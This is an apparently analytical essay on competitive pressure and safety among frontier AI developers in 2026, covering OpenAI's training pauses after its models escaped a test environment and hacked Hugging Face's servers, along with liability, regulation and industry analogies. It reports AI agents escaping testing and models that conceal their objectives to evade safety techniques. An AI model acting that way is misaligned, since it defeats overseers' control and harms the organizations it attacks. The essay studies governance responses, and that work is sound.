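| October | Does not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned | Meta introduces Muse Wonder, and Google opens Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users |
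| November | Releases GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, and Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |

There is little sign in this case that a rival copied OpenAI's restraint. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players tended to follow their rival's last move, but they were strangers who saw every choice. Anthropic and Google could see OpenAI's announcements and released models, but not how much work it had stopped.

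Whether rivals gained from the pauses is less clear. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI in September as "striving to regain" the initiative, so the company may already have been under pressure before it gave up the October release. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability on October 28, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on a different index on November 9. A successful release in October might have kept OpenAI in front, although nobody outside the company knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored.

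If OpenAI did lose a lead, it soon recovered. By November 17, less than seven weeks after the second pause ended, the research group Epoch AI was reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Rankings can't show whether customers or researchers moved to a competitor in the meantime, and those losses could last longer.

### Capability before and after July

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, so it can be used to compare the speed of progress before and after the breach. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on November 9.

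That is a gain of 5 points in the 67 days between the two releases. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, the expected gain would have been about 2.6 points, so progress at the frontier was nearly twice as fast as before. However, this comparison uses only two models, and the record rises in jumps when a company releases a new model.

The index would also be unlikely to reveal pauses as short as OpenAI's. If progress stopped for two weeks, the best score would fall about half a point behind the earlier trend. Adding the 11 days in September would bring the shortfall to about one point, much less than the difference between one leading model and the next. The scores can rule out a long halt across the industry, but not a two-week pause by a rival.

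Release dates have a similar weakness. Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview in April, released a safer version of Mythos in June, updated its leading models in early September and released Fable 5.2 in November. These dates are only part of its record, but they show no long gap after July. Google's four releases in seven weeks look more like an acceleration, though counting releases exaggerates the change if some are cheaper or more specialized versions. Gemini 4 Neon also ranked lower than Gemini 4 Carbon had three weeks earlier, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in between.

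### Other explanations

OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of both the breach and its August 6 conclusion that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. In July, before reaching that conclusion, it had already responded to the breach by withdrawing the research model, restricting its research clusters and accepting slower research. OpenAI also says the two-week training pause came after the breach and was meant to strengthen the systems in which it trained its models.

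The delay to Astra's release is harder to attribute to the breach. OpenAI's existing framework required stronger safeguards for a model with a Critical rating, so the company should have delayed Astra even without the breach. The breach may still have affected how seriously OpenAI applied the rule. OpenAI had just learned that a less capable model could get out of a test environment, which made a relaxed reading of the framework hard to defend. The more immediate cause of the September pause was another model's escape.

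OpenAI may also have worried about its staff. Its head of safety systems and several other people in senior safety or ethics roles had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with these concerns could pause without changing its view of the race.

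Rivals' behavior has other explanations too. The models that companies released in September were already well into development in July, and even those released in November may have depended on earlier decisions about chips, data and staff. A rival that became more cautious after the breach might therefore not show it until 2027. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. If that explanation is right, at least part of Google's rapid progress had little to do with OpenAI's absence.

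Government reviews also make the release dates harder to interpret. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with a new, voluntary federal process for examining models before release, which could have delayed some launches or grouped others together regardless of what the companies had learned from the breach.

According to Axios, every major AI lab had reported some kind of cyber incident by mid-August, so OpenAI's rivals were not an unaffected group to compare it with. Anthropic decided to continue partly because it judged its safeguards adequate after its own incidents, and it could have made the same decision without any competitors.

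### The limits of a single case

The episode counts against the idea that competition prevents a frontier developer from stopping. Stuart Russell had argued that investors would remove a chief executive who held back a model. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model, and it was still level with the leading developer in November. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* had expressed doubt that the August pause would last under commercial pressure. The pause did end quickly, but OpenAI stopped again a few weeks later.

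The two pauses lasted at most about 25 days in total, and OpenAI could make up the lost time. A company might accept a delay of that length and still refuse to wait six months for alignment research to catch up while its competitors carried on. OpenAI also had specific faults to repair and could resume training when it thought it had fixed them, whereas pacing would require it to hold back even when nothing had recently gone wrong.

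The breach also showed how developers respond to only one kind of harm. Hugging Face bore most of the damage, and OpenAI bore most of the cost of responding. Rivals learned something about the danger but lost little themselves. In the two-firm example, this was closer to a private penalty than to a shared harm, so it is unsurprising that the firm responsible changed its behavior most. An accident that cut off electricity to hospitals or turned customers against every AI company would give rivals much stronger reasons to respond. It might also make them more afraid of falling behind, and the events of 2026 don't show which effect would be larger.

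Much of the evidence also comes from OpenAI, which published far more about its own delays than an outsider could have discovered. If Google or Anthropic had quietly postponed a training run for a few weeks, the public record would look almost the same. Some of the apparent difference between OpenAI and its rivals may therefore reflect what each company chose to disclose.

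## What a single firm gains and loses from carelessness

In the two-firm example, a private penalty ends the race if it is larger than what a firm gains from speed. Company accounts and the law allow rough estimates of both amounts. The best figures come from Anthropic, which published detailed accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

### What a month is worth

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). An S-1 is the filing a company makes with the US financial regulator before it offers shares. Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. It reported a loss of about $80 billion for the half-year, but most of that came from a change in the accounting value of notes that convert into shares. Excluding that and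 other non-cash items, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third. That is a 45 percent increase in three months, or about 13 percent a month.

These figures give a rough idea of what a delay would cost. If all of the growth depends on new models and each one comes out a month late, Anthropic's revenue would be about 12 percent lower, a loss of nearly $2 billion a quarter at third-quarter levels. In the second quarter, it spent about 48 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. The delay would therefore cost about $1 billion a quarter if computing spending fell in proportion to revenue, and nearly $2 billion if Anthropic had to pay for the computing anyway.

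Some of the growth surely comes from selling existing models to new customers, which biases this estimate upward. The estimate is biased downward if customers who leave for a better model don't come back.

### Money promised and money raised

A developer can't easily cut its computing costs when it slows down. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a draft of the company's prospectus, leaked in September, showed a computing bill of $518 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. The public version listed $630 billion in contracts, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of that, or $441 billion. Even spread over ten years, that is about $850 million a week. During a pause in training, Anthropic could use some of this computing capacity to serve customers, but only if it had enough customers to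 fill it.

Anthropic could still afford to wait for a while. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its shares began trading on November 19. Its initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its investors would also have trouble removing an executive who slowed down, which is how Stuart Russell expected investors to respond. Mowshowitz notes that a special class of shares lets the founders keep control more or less indefinitely.

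Those founders still don't plan to slow down alone. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will limit the pace of its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Its business plan relies on AI that helps build its own successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. A company that believes this is closer to the developers in Tan's model, where the follower gets almost nothing, than to the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which can fall a year behind and still do reasonably well.

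OpenAI was already considering a delay to its share offering before the Hugging Face breach, so its decision to postpone may not have been purely a sacrifice for safety. The New York Times reported in June, before the breach, that the company was leaning toward a delay. One of the main considerations was the disappointing performance of SpaceX's shares after its own offering. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) gives another commercial reason, that chief executive Sam Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Altman later ruled out an offering in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment" given the safety concerns, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). He said OpenAI had to be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders." The breach may have strengthened the case for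 waiting.

OpenAI could also raise money privately. In late September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The lower valuation might reflect the September escape and the shelved model, or hard bargaining. It is still 25 percent above what Altman was reportedly hoping for before the breach. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, which may have raised the valuation by more than the accidents lowered it.

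### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers publish frameworks that set out which safeguards they will use as their models become more dangerous. Unconditional promises would limit how much speed a firm could gain by being careless, but several of the frameworks make exceptions for what rivals do.

Anthropic made its promise to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced it with a promise to match competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect eight days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, has an appendix called "Commitments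 Related to Competitors."

OpenAI makes a narrower exception. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with High capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. When it introduced that version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI began preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so these terms may change.

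Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company argued that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same.

A promise to match rivals can support restraint in an assurance game, because each firm knows that its own caution may encourage caution in others. It can also lower standards. If three developers each promise to be as careful as the other two, and one cuts a safeguard, the others can cut theirs and still keep their word. OpenAI's exception is safer in this respect because it requires a rival to have released a dangerous system, and suspicion of a coming release isn't enough. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and its leaders can reject the recommendations of their internal advisory group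 on safeguards, subject to oversight by a board committee.

### Negligence and strict liability

A developer whose system harms someone may have to pay damages. Under the law of negligence, the victim usually has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant fails to take reasonable care by omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

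Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. It is unclear whether they would apply it to training a frontier AI model.

Suppose skipping a safety measure lets a firm release its model a month earlier, a gain worth $3 billion. This is in line with the estimate for Anthropic if the firm would otherwise stay a month behind for two quarters. Skipping the measure adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cause $100 billion in harm, so expected harm rises by $10 billion. If the firm had to pay for all of that harm, it would keep the measure under strict liability, because the expected harm exceeds the gain. It would also keep the measure under negligence, because a court applying Hand's test would find it careless to skip it.

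The reasoning fails when the harm is greater than the firm can pay. Shareholders don't have to cover debts the company can't pay, so the most an accident can cost them is the value of the firm. Each accident in the table has an expected harm of $10 billion, but the rarer ones are more destructive. The last two columns show the damages that a firm worth $1 trillion and one worth $50 billion should expect to pay.

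| Harm from the accident | Added chance | Expected harm to society | Expected damages, $1 trillion firm | Expected damages, $50 billion firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $0.05 billion |

If speed is worth $3 billion to each firm, both take precautions against the first accident, only the larger firm does against the second, and neither does against the third. By being careless about the third, the larger firm gains $3 billion and expects to pay $1 billion, for an expected net gain of $2 billion. Society's expected net loss, after counting the firm's gain, is $7 billion.

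Liability should therefore work better on OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth more than $1 trillion, than on a small competitor with a similar model. It works worst for the disasters people fear most. The victims might also collect much less than a firm's value before the accident, because that value consists largely of expected future profits. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the victims might have to compete with the suppliers to whom it has promised $441 billion. But a firm's incentives are the same whether its owners lose their money to the victims or to a collapse in the share price.

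### How courts would judge a careless developer

When a firm can't pay in full, negligence can encourage more care than strict liability does. Suppose a $10 trillion accident has a 0.3 percent chance even if the $1 trillion firm takes every reasonable precaution, and a 0.4 percent chance if it skips one. Under strict liability, skipping the precaution raises the firm's expected damages from $3 billion to $4 billion. That extra $1 billion is less than the $3 billion it gains from speed. Under negligence, the firm owes nothing if it is careful and expects to pay $4 billion if it is careless, so it does better by taking the precaution.

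This advantage depends on courts recognizing carelessness. If they found the firm negligent less than three times in four, its expected damages would fall below $3 billion and it would skip the precaution. Courts might well do worse than that with a technology whose makers can't fully explain it. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its S-1 that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

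The same filing could help a victim in court. Anthropic told investors that misaligned behavior inside the company could lead to models operating outside its intended controls. After such a warning, it would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

A victim must also know whom to sue. Hugging Face knew that an AI system had broken into its servers but learned only five days later that the system was OpenAI's. If half of such accidents were never traced to a developer, expected damages would fall by half. Fear of lawsuits might also discourage a developer from looking for misbehavior by its own models, although hiding what it had found could lead to much larger penalties later.

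### Insurance

Insurance could cover part of what a developer can't pay. An insurer with enough money could compensate victims even if the developer went bankrupt. It could also charge careless developers higher premiums, so that they would pay a penalty every year, whether or not they had an accident.

Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If both pay the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss. The insurer must also be able to cover the accident. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack the necessary expertise.

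Insurance could therefore help most with breaches and outages that cost millions or a few billion dollars. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for those itself, so insurance would matter more for smaller developers. A government could require every developer to carry insurance up to a fixed amount, which would have an effect similar to Tan's deposit for an uncertified launch.

### Customers and staff

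In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI disclosed the July breach and another escape in September, which gave customers good reason to leave. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI and others in those months. He attributes this partly to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and partly to the quality of GPT-6 Astra. Customers may also have cared about the accidents, but model quality seems to have mattered more. Customers looking for a careful developer would also have had no obvious alternative, since OpenAI's main rivals had reported incidents of their own.

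A company can also lose customers by being cautious. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that it might delay or withhold a model if its tests showed the model needed more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships. Only the careful firm bears this loss, which gives it a reason to be less careful.

The US government has also penalized Anthropic for restricting its models. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using them because Anthropic would not permit every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic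 expects the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Although the restrictions concerned government use of the models rather than the risk of accidents, other developers could easily conclude that refusing a powerful customer is expensive.

Researchers can hurt a firm by leaving, and several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by the time of its August pause. No public data show how much their departures hurt the company. Jacob Coxon had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he criticized both when he resigned in September. A researcher who shares his view has no reason to move to a leading rival. If researchers leave the industry altogether, safety work may become harder for every developer, but no single firm loses ground for being less careful than the others.

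### What California's law adds

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about their compliance. Each framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating should have triggered special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

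OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that its framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already ranked first in tests of how well AI completes tasks on its own. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

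Even if the allegation is correct, the fine would probably not exceed a few million dollars. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned $10 million in about 80 minutes.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because breaking a published promise can lead to a fine. A company can avoid that risk by writing a vaguer promise or one that permits weaker safeguards when a rival has them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets," since a company can choose its own plan and change it later. But the law makes it harder to abandon a safeguard secretly, which helps rivals trust one another's published commitments.

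### European fines and investigations

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third-quarter revenue, the company will take in about $50 billion in 2026, and a 3 percent fine would be about $1.5 billion.

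A fine of that size would take most of a quarter's adjusted operating profit, and is roughly what a month's delay would cost Anthropic in a single quarter. But a firm deciding whether to take less care would multiply the fine by the chance of paying it. If that chance were one in four, the expected fine would be less than $400 million, well below the gain from speed.

Losing access to the European market could cost a company more than the fine. If Europe provided a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, for example, a three-month ban would cost the company about $3.4 billion in sales. A threat to ban a single dangerous model would be more credible than a threat to ban all of a company's products, because a total ban would hurt many European businesses.

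The Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their agents hacked other organizations' systems. The cases might depend on whether the law covers models that a company is still testing. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption protects such testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, a developer could face a large fine for a flaw in a released model but none for an escape during testing, even though the July breach came from testing.

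OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet both SB 53 and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its safety decisions, so regulators have to judge the company partly by rules it wrote itself.

### American federal proposals

The US government chose a lighter approach. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing." The accord leaves room for later laws, but for now a company that broke its commitments would risk little more than embarrassment.

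Anthropic had proposed something stricter in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued for treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, and companies would have to report serious incidents promptly.

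A power to block releases avoids the main weakness of liability, which is that a firm can't pay more in damages than it is worth. A government that blocks a release takes away the reward for rushing, regardless of what the firm can pay. In the earlier example, a firm that skipped the safety measure and then failed the test would lose its $3 billion gain, even if the accident it risked would have cost $10 trillion.

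However, the power to block a release would not have prevented the two best-known escapes of 2026, because they happened during OpenAI's internal testing and training. Amodei's proposal also includes security standards and incident reports, which could apply earlier, but its strongest penalty applies at deployment. Requiring approval before a large training run would cover more of the danger but slow development more.

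Critics have attacked the plan from opposite directions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that some would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to preserve its dominance. This objection has some force, because a company with $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue can pay for compulsory testing more easily than a new competitor can. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small firms, but not one trying to catch up with the leaders.

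Safety advocates complained that the bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress was too weak. After Politico published the confidential text on October 16, they pointed out that evaluators would need no license and that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model, according to The Next Web. That standard would make the penalty much less likely. If the gain from rushing is $3 billion and the government could stop only one dangerous release in ten, a firm that rushed would still expect to gain $2.7 billion. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough."

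### Penalties since July 2026

The formal penalties for the July breach are too small, too distant or too uncertain to make carelessness unprofitable for a company like OpenAI. In early December the European Commission had not opened its formal investigations, and any fine it imposes may depend on the research exemption. A fine under SB 53 would be trivial by comparison. Even the $100 million of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested would cost OpenAI less than 0.01 percent of the $1.25 trillion at which investors valued the company in November.

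OpenAI imposed the heavier burdens on itself, including its two pauses, its extra monitoring and the shelving of the model. These burdens were private penalties in that rivals did not have to bear them, but a less cautious firm could have had the same accident and refused to take these steps. A fine or a court judgment would be harder to avoid, so it is a better guide to how the next careless developer will behave.

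OpenAI's restraint suggests that it feared something other than a fine. Its owners have more than $1 trillion to lose, so they should worry about a much worse accident even if no regulator acts. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that destroyed the company would mean an expected loss of $12.5 billion, several times the value of the month's lead in the example. A competitor worth $50 billion would have an expected loss of only $500 million from the same risk, and might accept it to catch up.

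## How other industries and governments responded to shocks

Older industries have also had disasters that threatened every company in them, and enough time has passed to judge their responses. American nuclear operators began inspecting one another after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and they still do. Chemical companies adopted a voluntary code after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, but it achieved less. Clothing brands signed an enforceable contract with trade unions after the Rana Plaza factory collapse of 2013. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States instead responded by racing harder.

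### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The plant contained the damage, but the public reaction kept the US nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011). The commission studied nuclear safety as a possible model for offshore drilling.

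The accident hurt even operators that had done nothing wrong. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes one industry leader's conclusion that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The operators also had a direct financial stake in one another's safety. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, points out that federal nuclear liability law made them, in effect, one another's insurers.

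After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, eight senior utility executives formed a committee in April 1979 to coordinate the industry's response, according to the National Academies. In December, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. INPO's leaders later admitted to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, that they had equated safety with obeying regulations, according to the commission's transcript.

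The National Commission described how INPO worked in about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors. INPO inspected every site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two weeks reviewing its findings. INPO could attract qualified people because it matched the industry's salaries.

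Each site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the result at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public but told the NRC if it found serious problems.

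The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Their mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, could view the grades at INPO's offices and charged less for sites that scored well. INPO membership was nominally voluntary, but no operator had ever left, and a utility could hardly run a reactor without it. An operator that left would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably have risked losing its coverage.

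INPO needed years to gain this authority. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, without success. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, and INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the company's plan for restarting it. In 1988 several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

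Peer pressure therefore failed at Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant. Critics thought the NRC was too weak for this role. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the government watchdog group POGO, took its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself.

The National Commission credits INPO with part of a large improvement in safety. Emergency shutdowns became much less common, and the collective rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every operator belonged to it, which leaves no nonmembers for comparison, and the NRC inspected them all too.

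The arrangement has lasted. INPO helped write the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025. The NRC's role may soon change, because its staff have proposed streamlining the agency's inspections.

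### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favorable view of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Canadian companies launched a safety program called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main US trade association adopted it in October 1989, almost five years after the disaster.

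*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the rules of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

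To test whether the program worked, King and Lenox compared members with nonmembers between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants had reported to the US government. About 1,500 firms owned these plants, and 130 of them belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

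Members were dirtier than similar firms when the program began, and afterward their scores improved by 0.045 standard deviations a year less than nonmembers' scores. Total emissions show a similar difference. After 1990, nonmembers' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped nonmembers more than members, perhaps by drawing outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined.

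The finding that members did worse calls for caution. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap in scores was no longer statistically significant. But that method can only detect a change in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more fully. King and Lenox are more confident that the program did not speed up members' progress than that it slowed it down. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so nonmembers were a demanding comparison.

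In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A second method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 percent if the starting rate was the same. An accident can injure a company's own workers and stop its production, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If that explains the difference, a voluntary code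 does the most good where carelessness already hurts the company itself.

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, a plausible fix for the program's main weakness. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents. These studies could have missed a small benefit, but they suggest that an auditor changes little unless a bad audit has consequences.

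Responsible Care did help protect chemical companies from the effects of each other's accidents. Barnett and King found that one company's accident did more harm to the others after Bhopal, and less harm after the program began. That shared harm had been the companies' reason to reform, so a program that reduces it without making members cleaner could weaken the pressure for anything stricter.

### Garment factories after Rana Plaza

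The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed on April 24, 2013, killing at least 1,138 people. Three weeks later, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding five-year agreement. It began with 40 brands and retailers and had 220 by July 2015, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by the International Accord, which now oversees the agreement.

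The brands did not own the factories, but they had influence as customers. The Accord required them to name their suppliers and let independent engineers inspect the buildings for structural, electrical and fire hazards. It published each inspection report with a plan for repairs. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety*, brands and factories together had to compensate workers whenever repairs closed a factory. Brands also had to make suppliers meet the repair deadlines and agree commercial terms that let suppliers afford the work, so that a brand could not demand safer buildings while paying too little to make them possible.

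The unions could take a brand to arbitration, where a private tribunal makes a binding decision. In 2016 two global unions brought cases accusing two brands of failing to enforce deadlines or help make repairs affordable, Just Style reported. A tribunal in The Hague unanimously allowed the cases to proceed, and both brands then settled. LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018), a law firm's note, says that these were the first arbitrations under the Accord and that the brands' names remain confidential.

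One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*. The repair money averaged at most about $13,000 per factory. The settlement was small for a multinational company, but the cases showed other brands that the unions would use their power to enforce the agreement. The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* reports that lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills warned companies considering the 2018 version of the agreement about its "potentially far-reaching impact."

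More than 190 brands and retailers signed the 2018 agreement despite its strict terms, and negotiators renewed the arrangement again in 2021 and 2023. Since June 2020, a Bangladeshi council has carried out the inspections. Brands, unions and manufacturers each have six of its 18 board seats, so factory owners now help run the system that inspects them.

By September 30, 2026, the agreement covered 248 brands and retailers, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers. Inspectors had made 76,804 visits and recorded 297,126 safety findings, and factories had completed an average of 81 percent of the required repairs. The International Accord, which reported these figures, said many factories were behind schedule. The figures don't measure lives saved, but they are more informative than a company's assessment of itself because anyone can look up the inspection report for a particular factory.

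### Sputnik and the race it sped up

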